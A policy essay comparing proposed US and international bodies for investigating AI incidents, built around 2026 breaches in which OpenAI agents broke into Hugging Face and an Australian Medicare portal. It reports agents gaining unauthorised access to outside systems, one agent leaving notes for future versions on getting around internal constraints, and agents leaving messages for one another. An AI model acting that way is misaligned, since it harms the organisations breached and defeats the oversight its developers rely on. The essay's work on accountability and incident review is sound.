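On 18 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that members of both parties were backing a board to review cyber and AI incidents. The proposal came amid a series of technology outages. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for AI agents used by the federal government, and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies.

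The connection with outages could make this board's remit broader than Markey's. An outage can start with a faulty software update or an agent's mistake, without an intruder. If the board can review such cases, it could investigate the port closure, which Markey's board might be unable to do. But ordinary technology failures are common, and under a wide remit they could take up most of a small board's time.

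Its name recalls the Cyber Safety Review Board. A board based on statute would be harder to abolish than one based on an executive order, but it matters more whether the board has permanent investigators and can demand evidence. A revived panel of officials and executives with other jobs would have the same conflicts of interest as before, even if Congress authorized it.

This bill had not become law either. Its advantage over Markey's is the support from both parties.

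### GovAI's seven recommendations

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, approached the problem through the reporting laws. Its brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, written by Zaheed Kara and dated 18 September, notes that the public had learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents had hacked, and government testers. None of the information had come from official reporting systems, although several jurisdictions had them.

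OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but EU rules do not make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI therefore recommends that policymakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
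4. require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer
5. specify what data frontier developers must preserve
6. pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports
7. require developers to plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and make sure the industry shares the lessons

The first two would cover cases that current laws miss, such as the warning signs inside OpenAI in the weeks before the attack. An outside investigator who had heard of them in time might have questioned the decision to resume testing.

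Only the third recommendation, independent investigation, goes beyond a better reporting law. The developer would no longer decide whether to admit outsiders after a serious incident. A government board could investigate, or an organisation like METR could do so under rules that the developer did not write. The second option would be quicker to set up, but someone would still have to choose the investigators, settle disputes over access and decide what they could publish. If the company made those decisions, the inquiry would have many of the same limits as the one in August.

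The recommendation on tracing agents addresses the problem of identifying an agent's developer, which investigators must do before they can subpoena the company. Aircraft accident investigators rarely have this problem, but even OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents.

Much of the evidence is easy to lose, as the Microsoft and OpenAI inquiries both showed. A data preservation rule would need to require developers to keep certain records at all times, since nobody knows in advance which run will go wrong. Once an incident came to light, developers would also have to keep the related models, test environments and internal messages in a state that investigators could use.

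A permanent record of everything would be expensive and would include a lot of private information about users. A sensible starting point would be to keep the records that Ezell and colleagues listed in 2025 for a limited time after ordinary runs, and for a longer limited time after an incident.

The sixth recommendation concerns safe harbours, rules that protect people or companies who report in good faith from some of the legal consequences. A company that discovers its agents have broken into someone's computers now has a strong reason to call its lawyers before it reports the incident, because the report may describe the company's own violation of the law. A safe harbour could, for example, keep the contents of a report out of a penalty case if the report was prompt and complete. Prosecutors could still prove the violation with other evidence.

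If the legal protection covered the conduct as well as the report, a developer could run a reckless test and escape punishment by reporting it quickly. Victims such as Hugging Face would reasonably object. Nobody knows how much more companies would disclose if only the report were protected, which is a good reason to try a pilot first.

### The Brennan Center's plan for Congress

Congress could also investigate AI incidents itself. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, an expert brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that the government must evaluate the systemic failures behind such incidents with the aim of "establishing meaningful regulation".

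Congressional committees could start sooner than a new agency because they already have subpoena power and would not have to wait for a new law, Senate confirmations or hiring. They could also call the OpenAI managers who decided to resume the tests in July to testify about that decision, which METR and Redwood were not permitted to examine. The committee members who heard the evidence could then write the legislation.

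A committee would still be a poor substitute for a permanent board. Its members are politicians, the party in control decides whom to call, and witnesses bring lawyers. It would need outside experts to read more than a thousand transcripts. Such an inquiry suits the broad question of why so many companies lost control of their agents in one summer, but it would be a slow and clumsy way to handle each new incident.

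Some congressional scrutiny had begun by September, but it was scattered. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) describes separate demands for information from Democrats and Republicans. OpenAI can answer each demand separately, but a joint inquiry would be better able to compare its answers and recall witnesses when the answers conflicted.

### The proposals compared

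A dash in the table means that the answer is unknown, not that it is no.

| Question | September call | Markey bill | November bill | GovAI | Toh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which events? | Serious AI incidents | Agent hacks affecting federal systems or critical infrastructure; some near misses | Cyber and AI incidents | Serious incidents and near misses, including internal ones | Failures involving rogue AI agents |
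| Who can start an inquiry? | The agency, once a trigger is met | — | — | The law would require one in serious cases | Congress |
| What evidence can it compel? | Documents and testimony | Testimony, by subpoena | — | Developers must preserve specified data | Whatever a committee can subpoena |
| Who appoints and pays? | — | President appoints, Senate confirms; funding — | — | — | Congress |
| What does it publish? | An account of the incident, with some secrets protected | — | — | Lessons for the industry | — |
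| Can anyone use its findings in court? | — | The board assigns no fault or liability; use by others — | — | Pilot safe harbours for those who report | — |

The proposals complement each other. Markey's would create an investigation board, but the board would need the reports and preserved records that GovAI calls for. Without them, it might learn of an incident from the news and find that the evidence no longer existed.

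### Could the boards have investigated Hugging Face?

Markey introduced his bill in response to the summer's breaches, but it is uncertain whether his board could have investigated the best-known one, the attack on Hugging Face, under its main power. Hugging Face is a private company, so the board could have treated the attack as one on federal systems only with evidence that the agents had used it to reach a federal agency's data or computers.

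Critical infrastructure is a better argument. US law usually defines it as systems so vital that their loss would seriously damage national security, the economy or public health. The government also treats information technology as a critical sector, so Hugging Face would probably qualify if being in that sector were enough. If the board had to show that losing this one platform would cause national damage, OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue that it would not.

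The easiest route would be through the AI supply chain. The breach is a good example of a systemic weakness, because developers around the world download models and datasets from Hugging Face, and an intruder who tampered with them could affect many other companies. But a study of such weaknesses might not carry the same powers as a review of a particular attack, and OpenAI could challenge a subpoena on that ground. The near-miss provision would help less, because the agents did break in.

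So the board could probably have produced a report on the breach, but it might have spent its first months in court over whether it could demand OpenAI's transcripts. Congress could avoid this by adding a trigger, such as any case where a developer's agent gains unauthorised access to an outsider's systems. That would cover the Hugging Face breach without requiring anyone to decide how vital the victim was.

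The same change would also cover a case that emerged in the week Markey introduced the bill. Johnson reports that OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the Australian government's social services agency. The breach happened in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August. According to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the company told his government only on 10 September, in an email to a general inbox. The agents belonged to an American company, but the portal is not a US federal system and is unlikely to count as American critical infrastructure.

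Whether the November board would have reviewed the Hugging Face breach depends on what triggers its reviews. If Congress copied the 2021 order, the President or the Secretary of Homeland Security could have ordered a review regardless of the victim's importance, but could also have declined to.

### Objections to a national board

The NTSB's budget gives a rough idea of what a board would cost. NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025) asked for $145 million to fund 445 full-time positions, or about $326,000 each, including overheads. At that rate, a board with 50 staff would cost around $16 million a year. AI researchers are expensive, and so is the computing power to analyse evidence, but even ten inquiries a year that each matched METR's $400,000 in credits would add only $4 million.

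Recruitment looks like a bigger problem than money. According to the NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission*, departures and a federal hiring freeze had cut the agency's staff by 29 people from a high in fiscal year 2024, and it expected to lose more. A new board would have to recruit under similar conditions, in a field where private companies can pay far more. It could borrow specialists from universities, institutes and non-profits, but it would need its own core staff to check their work.

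**Duplication.** AI companies already face many investigators. According to a lawyers' guide in the National Law Review, federal agencies, state attorneys general and congressional committees are all applying existing powers to AI, under legal theories that overlap and sometimes conflict. On 4 August, for example, state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection law.

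Their letter, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), relies on press reports of earlier warning signs. An agent had left notes in OpenAI's infrastructure, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get around the company's internal constraints. Some earlier tests had found disconnected monitoring systems. Employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of data from simultaneous evaluations.

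The attorneys general want to know whether OpenAI broke the law. A safety board would want to follow up the same three leads to find out why the warnings did not stop the tests, and its answer would be useful to other developers even if OpenAI had done nothing illegal.

Giving one agency priority, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, would reduce the repetition, but this would be easier to arrange among federal agencies than between the board and the states. If a federal inquiry could delay California's lawsuit, for example, the groups behind the ARI letter would probably see that as an attack on state powers. The board could instead share its evidence with the states, but companies would then have good reason to treat its investigators like prosecutors.

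A board could expose trade secrets, because it would need to see transcripts, training records and perhaps the models themselves. Competitors and foreign governments would also like to have this material, so the worry about leaks is fair. In October 2026, Nextgov/FCW reported a leak of Department of Homeland Security personnel data, including contact details and sensitive job information. A hacktivist group claimed responsibility.

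The usual answer is to protect confidential material by law, as Arnold and Llerena propose. This limits what the board can publish, but it does not keep hackers out. It would be safer for investigators to work on the developer's premises and take away only what they needed for their findings, provided they controlled the searches themselves.

The board should also make the final decision on redactions, as the NTSB does. If the developer decides, the public may learn very little about how it trains its models, even though that training may have caused the incident.

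Companies might become less candid and stop inviting outsiders in if a government board could follow up with a subpoena. Some of METR's conversations with OpenAI researchers might not have happened if lawyers had been preparing for a formal inquiry.

Aviation suggests that an investigator can have the power to compel evidence and still get voluntary cooperation. Manufacturers send their engineers to help the NTSB even though it could subpoena them, partly because it would otherwise investigate without their expertise. Voluntary inquiries also have problems with candour, as METR admitted about its report on OpenAI.

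The promise in Markey's bill not to assign fault would help somewhat, but it restrains only the board. A plaintiff's lawyer can still infer fault from a report that doesn't assign it. To get engineers to speak freely, Congress would also have to limit the use of the board's reports and interviews in court, as it has done with NTSB reports. This is probably the most important protection to settle before the board opens its first case.

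### The White House accord

The Trump administration's main alternative is an agreement with the companies. On 29 September the President met technology executives at the White House to discuss what he calls "super intelligence", according to Nextgov/FCW. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI cites the accord in support of its embedded assessors.

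One clear advantage of the accord over the bills is that companies have begun to act on it. Apollo Research and Transluce could start work at OpenAI without waiting for Congress. If the assessors find a serious weakness before it causes an incident, they will do more good than an investigator could afterwards.

But a company can satisfy a promise to work with evaluators through a narrow research project, without agreeing to admit investigators after an accident. Two weeks before the White House meeting, the ARI coalition had welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments but warned that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". Tom Wheeler took a similar position in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and stressed the need to make AI companies' decisions serve the public interest.

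The accord and a board could work together, since assessors who already know a company's systems would be valuable to an investigator. But they also compete politically, because opponents of a board can argue that the assessors already provide outside scrutiny, at least until the next serious incident shows how extensive that scrutiny is.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Members of the new Congress would then have to reintroduce them.

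Democrats won both houses in November. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects the new Congress to put AI at the top of its agenda, hold hearings and issue subpoenas. The new committee chairs can start an inquiry of the kind Toh wants without the President's agreement, which makes it the easiest of these proposals to carry out.

A board would be harder to establish, because President Trump would have to sign the bill or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. The dismissals at the Cyber Safety Review Board and the NTSB suggest that his administration places little value on independent investigators. But the accord shows that it does not oppose all outside scrutiny, and a board with support from both parties would be more difficult to reject than one backed only by Democrats.

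Some Republicans are interested in AI safety legislation. In September, LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cited a Semafor report that Democrat Amy Klobuchar was working on a bipartisan safety bill with Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. An Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely prompted the talks. A board might have its best chance as part of a larger bill like this, because few members would need to use their political influence for the board alone.

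A larger bill would also be more contentious, especially over state laws. According to Common Dreams, critics see the proposed American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act as mainly an attempt to limit AI regulation. Supporters of limiting regulation might accept a federal investigator in return for weaker state laws. That would be a bad trade for the ARI coalition, because a board that cannot issue rules or penalties would not replace state regulation.

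Even if Congress passed Markey's design in the spring of 2027, the board could not start work immediately. President Trump would have to nominate the first members, the Senate would have to confirm them, and the members would then have to find investigators who could read an AI agent's transcripts.

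## International proposals of 2026 and why none has been adopted

A US board could at least subpoena an American company, which Australia could not do after one of OpenAI's agents broke into a government website in June 2026. The model, its transcripts and the engineers who understood them were all in another country, so the case is a good test of what an affected state can find out for itself.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

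The agent was doing an ordinary research task. According to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an OpenAI team had asked an internal model on 18 June (already 19 June in Australia) to look up public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, at four or five in the morning, it turned to a portal of statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system.

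OpenAI later explained that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

OpenAI found the activity while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face breach, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, the company notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws. Agency staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

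Albanese made the breach public on 23 September, while he was in New York for the UN General Assembly. OpenAI apologised six days later. In *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, Smalley and Greig (2026) report that the company said it had waited so that it could investigate and give the government a full account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI was responsible for the month's delay before the email, and Australia was responsible for part of the nine-day delay that followed.

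### What Canberra could demand

Albanese ordered a forensic investigation and told Sam Altman of Australia's "extreme concern". Services Australia could examine its own server, which might show what the agent had done there. Investigators would need the agent's transcript and instructions to learn why it had done it, and OpenAI had both. The company's email offered a briefing and "supporting evidence", but OpenAI would decide what to include.

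Parliament had the same difficulty with witnesses. Altman declined to appear at an AI committee's hearing in Sydney on 6 October, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who flew in to testify voluntarily and began with an apology. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that Kwon also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written.

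OpenAI also decided which breaches were worth reporting. Besides Services Australia, its agents had entered systems at the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health. The company said the activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". That may be right, but an American company was applying its own test to what its agent had done on an Australian government website.

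Police can request evidence from abroad through legal assistance treaties, but these exist for criminal cases, so a safety investigator, who isn't building one, could not use them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) relays the Guardian's report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident.

The government's main response was a review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, released on 24 September, covered whether Australia's laws, reporting rules and arrangements between agencies were adequate, but not why OpenAI had trained a model that behaved this way or let it run without stronger controls. Services Australia helped with the review, although the review was also examining its handling of the email.

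PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also accepts that Australia will keep relying on "constructive cooperation" from AI companies, since they know the most about their own models. One recommendation is to encourage them to set up research and safety work in Australia "to maximise leverage". This makes some sense, because an Australian regulator can more easily reach people and records in Sydney than in San Francisco. But it could also reduce Australia's leverage if ministers became reluctant to upset a large investor.

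On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. They include considering a mandatory deadline for reporting AI safety incidents, and protections to encourage early reports of incidents and near misses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reported that the government would also create a regulator. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Companies might have to notify the government quickly, publish their safety frameworks and allow independent evaluation of their models.

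A country can set such conditions for companies that want to do business there and punish those that break them. It is less clear that Australia could use them to get the records it lacked in September. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* describes rules for frontier developers operating in Australia, but the model that broke into the portal was unreleased and in internal use at OpenAI. If a company refused to hand over a transcript, Australia might fine it but still wouldn't have the transcript.

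Under aviation's rules, Australia would have led the inquiry as the state where the accident happened, and the United States would have sent a representative. Australia has not asked for anything so ambitious. The terms of reference mention its work on "a global approach to common standards for safety incident reporting", and the review calls for international cooperation on standards and oversight. Common reporting standards would have given the Australian government earlier and better notice than the email it received.

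### Four international initiatives

In May 2026, The Express Tribune, drawing on Bloomberg, reported in *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) that OpenAI supported a body of leading governments, led by the United States and with China as a member. The body would develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. It could also give rival governments a place to talk. Although the headline calls the body a watchdog, the article describes no power to inspect.

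On 21 September, OpenAI again proposed international standards, Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*. The United States would again lead, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the US government to use existing organisations such as CAISI, the US institute that tests advanced models, and to work with other countries on technical standards for frontier AI. These would include standards for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.

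Better standards for tracking misalignment would produce better records for an investigator, but would not give anyone the right to see them after an accident. OpenAI also made this appeal for international cooperation at an awkward time, two days before Albanese said publicly that the company had waited weeks to notify his government of a breach.

China supports a different organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, with the city as its likely headquarters. He presented it as a way to spread access to AI, especially in developing countries, and to coordinate rules and technical standards. It resembles the technology-sharing bodies researchers sketched in 2023 more than an accident board, and the original proposal gave it no power to investigate a company or a state.

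The Shared AI Findings Exchange, drafted under the Linux Foundation, does not depend on a treaty. The foundation is a non-profit that hosts shared software projects and gets much of its money from technology companies. An exchange could be valuable when several developers have the same weakness without knowing it. For example, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute both found agents leaving messages for one another, and a developer that had heard about the first case could have looked for the second. But the foundation has no legal authority, so a company could keep an embarrassing finding to itself.

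The United Nations has gone ahead with the looser arrangement that its advisory body recommended in 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The panel assesses existing research and the dialogue lets governments compare their policies, but neither examines individual incidents.

In the table, a dash means that the answer is unknown.

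| Question | OpenAI's proposed body | World AI Cooperation Organization | Shared AI Findings Exchange | UN panel and dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which events? | Risks and vulnerabilities; no definition of an incident | — | Findings that participants share; threshold — | No individual incidents |
| Who can start an inquiry? | — | — | — | Nobody |
| What evidence can it compel? | No power described | No power in the 2025 proposal | None | None |
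| Who appoints it, and who pays? | Governments, led by the United States; funding — | Governments, led by China; funding — | — | The General Assembly appoints the panel; funding — |
| What does it publish? | Safety benchmarks; incident findings — | — | — | The panel's assessments of research |
| Can anyone use its findings in court? | — | — | — | — |

How each proposed body would get evidence matters most. If any of these bodies had existed in its proposed form in September, Australia could have used it to discuss the portal breach or compare it with others, but would still have had to ask OpenAI for the transcript.

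### Reasons that governments and companies have given

The US government has objected in principle to international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Most of the leading developers are American, so its objection is probably the most important obstacle.

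The objection applies fully to an agency that licenses models or inspects data centres, but less to an investigator that only publishes the causes of incidents and recommendations. Such an investigator would control very little, although it would still need some right to demand records from American companies, which US officials would probably resist. The administration seems more willing to deal with China directly than to give a new organisation authority over American companies. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI safety in September, in the same week that OpenAI published its proposals.

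China has been friendlier to international governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supports discussions within the United Nations but insists on respect for national sovereignty. It is unclear from such statements whether China would let foreign investigators read a Chinese developer's logs. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the general trend, and two rival proposals for a global body, each with a different country in the lead, are further evidence of it.

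Rivalry alone does not rule out joint investigations. When a China Eastern airliner crashed in southern China in March 2022, the NTSB sent people to help and its Washington laboratory worked on the flight recorders, although the American and Chinese governments were on poor terms then too. But two years later, China had published only brief interim statements. Aviation rules allowed American experts to join the inquiry but could not require China to tell the public what had happened.

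Companies object mainly on grounds of secrecy, as Anthropic did when it withheld METR's unredacted report from a committee of the British Parliament. Their concern grows with the number of governments involved. A company might trust a few cleared officials in Washington but refuse to send the same file to an organisation with staff from forty countries, including China.

How much trade secrecy matters depends on the incident. To explain the Medicare breach, investigators would first want the agent's instructions, its transcript and the settings of the test. None of these would let a rival copy the model. To find out whether training had rewarded the agent for getting around obstacles, they would then need some of OpenAI's most valuable information. An international inquiry could learn a lot before it needed that information.

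The victims of an AI incident also have secrets to protect. The June transcript presumably shows how to break into a Services Australia server, and the records of similar breaches would expose weaknesses in other organisations. Australia would not want foreigners to see them at least until it had repaired the flaw. An investigator would therefore need rules to protect the countries asking for help as well as the companies under investigation.

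Cost is another stated reason. The UN's advisory body found little support among governments for an expensive new organisation. But a small team of investigators would cost far less than an IAEA for AI. A US board with 50 staff might cost $16 million a year. By October, OpenAI was spending about that much each month on reviewing its records for misaligned behaviour, based on Information Age's figure of more than $500,000 a day.

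### Reasons that nobody has given officially

Other explanations are inferences. They may be correct, but no government has named them as its reason for doing without an international investigator.

Fear of liability is the most plausible of these reasons. An investigator's report on the Medicare breach could become the basis for lawsuits in several countries at once. But the legal risk has been smaller than this suggests. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, argue that companies are mostly not responsible when their agents hack someone. The US computer crime law requires proof that the attacker intended to get in without authorisation, and it is hard to say who had that intention when an agent acted by itself.

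California has sued OpenAI, and Australia is considering a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because he thinks they are too rich for fines to work. Australia is also exploring protections for those who report incidents, modelled on existing rules that limit how agencies can use what a company tells them about a cyberattack. Stronger penalties without such protections would make it harder to recruit companies for an international scheme.

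OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian committee that they would welcome a duty to report incidents, so fear of liability evidently does not stop them from accepting one. But companies write these reports themselves, and letting a foreign investigator read the transcripts would be a much larger concession.

**The lack of an agreed definition** is easier to document. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the US state laws. In Europe, the Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI has its own criterion for when to tell governments about an incident, as the Institute of Health and Welfare found. Albanese described the Medicare breach as minor for people's privacy but serious for what it implied. A threshold based on harm done would take into account only the effect on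 privacy.

Governments could investigate one kind of AI incident before agreeing on a definition that covers every kind. A useful first category would be cases in which an AI agent gets into a computer system in another country without permission. This would cover the Medicare portal case, and governments would not have to settle whether a chatbot's rude replies count as an international incident. The lack of a shared definition of an AI incident better explains why reporting laws are inconsistent with one another than why no international investigator exists.

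**There are too many incidents and too few investigators.** By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. It was using around 7,000 specialised chips to search about 50 petabytes of data, and Pearlman reports that the review went back to tests from November 2025. Other companies have had incidents too. Fischer and Presta note that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

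No international team could investigate all of these from the beginning. Three of the best-qualified people available needed six days on site, with extensive help from AI, to answer a limited set of questions about one attack. People with that experience are scarce, and several now work as assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

Accident boards don't investigate everything. The NTSB investigates only some highway crashes and doesn't send anyone to the scene of many air accidents. An international team could let developers do the searching, test a random sample of the results as METR did at OpenAI, and pick two or three cases a year from which it could learn something new. The volume of incidents is a reason to choose carefully, but also a reason to have one body that sees all the reports, since the Australian government could hardly know whether its breach resembled the other hundred.

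The lack of national boards seems the most serious of these practical problems. Annex 13 works through each country's own investigators, and AI has no such network to coordinate. The bills for a US board have not passed, so an Australian investigator would have no counterpart in Washington. Australia is still planning its own regulator. Britain's institute can do the technical work but has no right to demand evidence.

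Still, governments agreed on international rules for investigating air accidents before they had ideal national boards. The 1944 Chicago Convention required an inquiry into certain accidents, and ICAO adopted Annex 13 in 1951. The United States had no National Transportation Safety Board until 1967, although another agency investigated crashes before then. The international rules gave governments a reason to build their own capacity. An AI agreement could do the same by requiring each member to name someone who can investigate and someone who can obtain the evidence.

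The US government could remove several of these obstacles by setting up its own board and letting it share evidence with affected countries. If it refused, other governments could still agree on the definition, train the staff and find the money, but they could not make OpenAI open its records in California.

### The case for waiting

Opponents of an international body could accept everything above and still reasonably argue that the United States should act first, because most of the evidence and most of the people to question are there. An American board could investigate the Medicare breach, give Australia the findings and let an Australian expert take part. An international organisation with the same job would need the same American cooperation, as well as a headquarters, a budget and years of negotiation over access to evidence.

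The harm so far also looks modest. No personal details appear to have left the Medicare portal, and most of the reported attacks by rogue agents did not expose personal data, according to Fischer and Presta. Ordinary pressure has produced results. OpenAI sent a senior executive across the Pacific, promised to notify victims immediately and said it had blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned. Agents also change quickly, so rules written for the incidents of 2026 might be a poor fit by the time enough governments had ratified a treaty.

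This is a strong argument against founding a large agency now, but a weaker one against giving affected countries any rights at all. The Medicare portal case might fall outside the authority of the US board proposed in Senator Markey's bill. Even a board with broader authority would have its own priorities, and Australia could not make it take the case. Such a board also could not investigate a Chinese developer if its agent damaged a hospital in Kenya.

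Pressure also works best for countries with leverage. Albanese could take his complaint to Altman in the week of the General Assembly, with the world's press nearby, and Australia is a market where OpenAI hopes to expand. Many of the countries whose organisations are on OpenAI's list may have neither advantage. A breach can also be a good warning precisely because it did little harm. PM&C similarly wrote that the incident mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness.

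So there are convincing reasons to wait before creating an organisation with a headquarters and a large staff. A short agreement on who may see the evidence after a cross-border incident would take less time, and there is much less reason to delay it.

### Steps that need no new organisation

The easiest improvement would be a contact list. Countries in the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, already keep a contact point open around the clock for urgent requests. An equivalent for AI incidents would name one office in each country and one at each frontier developer. With such a list, OpenAI's email to Australia would within hours have reached someone who understood it, and the Prime Minister's office might not have had to wait nine days, though OpenAI would not have written any earlier.

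A shared reporting format would improve the content of incident reports. In February 2025, the OECD published a common framework for AI incident reports, with 29 criteria for describing what happened. OpenAI's message to Services Australia ran to five paragraphs. A standard form could have required OpenAI to state which model was involved, what task the model had, which other systems it had reached and what records the company was preserving. Governments could then compare cases and notice patterns. However, the company would still supply the answers, and a form alone would not let governments ask follow-up questions.

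Governments with victims of the same developer could go further by holding a joint inquiry. They could agree on one set of questions, combine the evidence from their own servers and send one team to the company. OpenAI would have less reason to complain about repeating itself and would find it harder to give each government a different answer. The institutes in the international network have tested models together, so some of the people involved already know one another.

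Privacy regulators have tried something similar. In 2020 the Australian and British authorities opened a joint investigation of Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet. They worked on the facts together, and each reached its own decision under its own law. Clearview then challenged the British regulator's jurisdiction in court. The company had more reason to fight because this was an enforcement case, but the precedent suggests that two cooperating governments may still have trouble with an unwilling company in a third country.

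A roster of experts would deal with the shortage of people. Governments would agree in advance on specialists in areas such as agent behaviour, cybersecurity and accident investigation, check their conflicts of interest and arrange their security clearances. A country with no AI institute could then ask for help within days. PM&C's review recommends that Australia explore secondments and technical placements with frontier companies. These would give officials useful experience, but an official who has recently finished a placement at a company should probably not investigate that company. The specialists would also need records to examine, which a roster alone would not provide.

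Of these steps, the joint inquiry comes closest to a safety investigation and depends most on the United States. If the United States took part, it could use its legal powers to obtain records and share what the others needed. If it stayed out, the team would have to ask the company for permission, as METR did in July. That might be enough for a first attempt. Kwon told the Australian committee that safety would require "a collective effort of like-minded countries as well as organisations", and OpenAI has promised to help governments work out how to respond to such incidents. The company could start by letting a joint team read the complete transcript from June and publish what it found.
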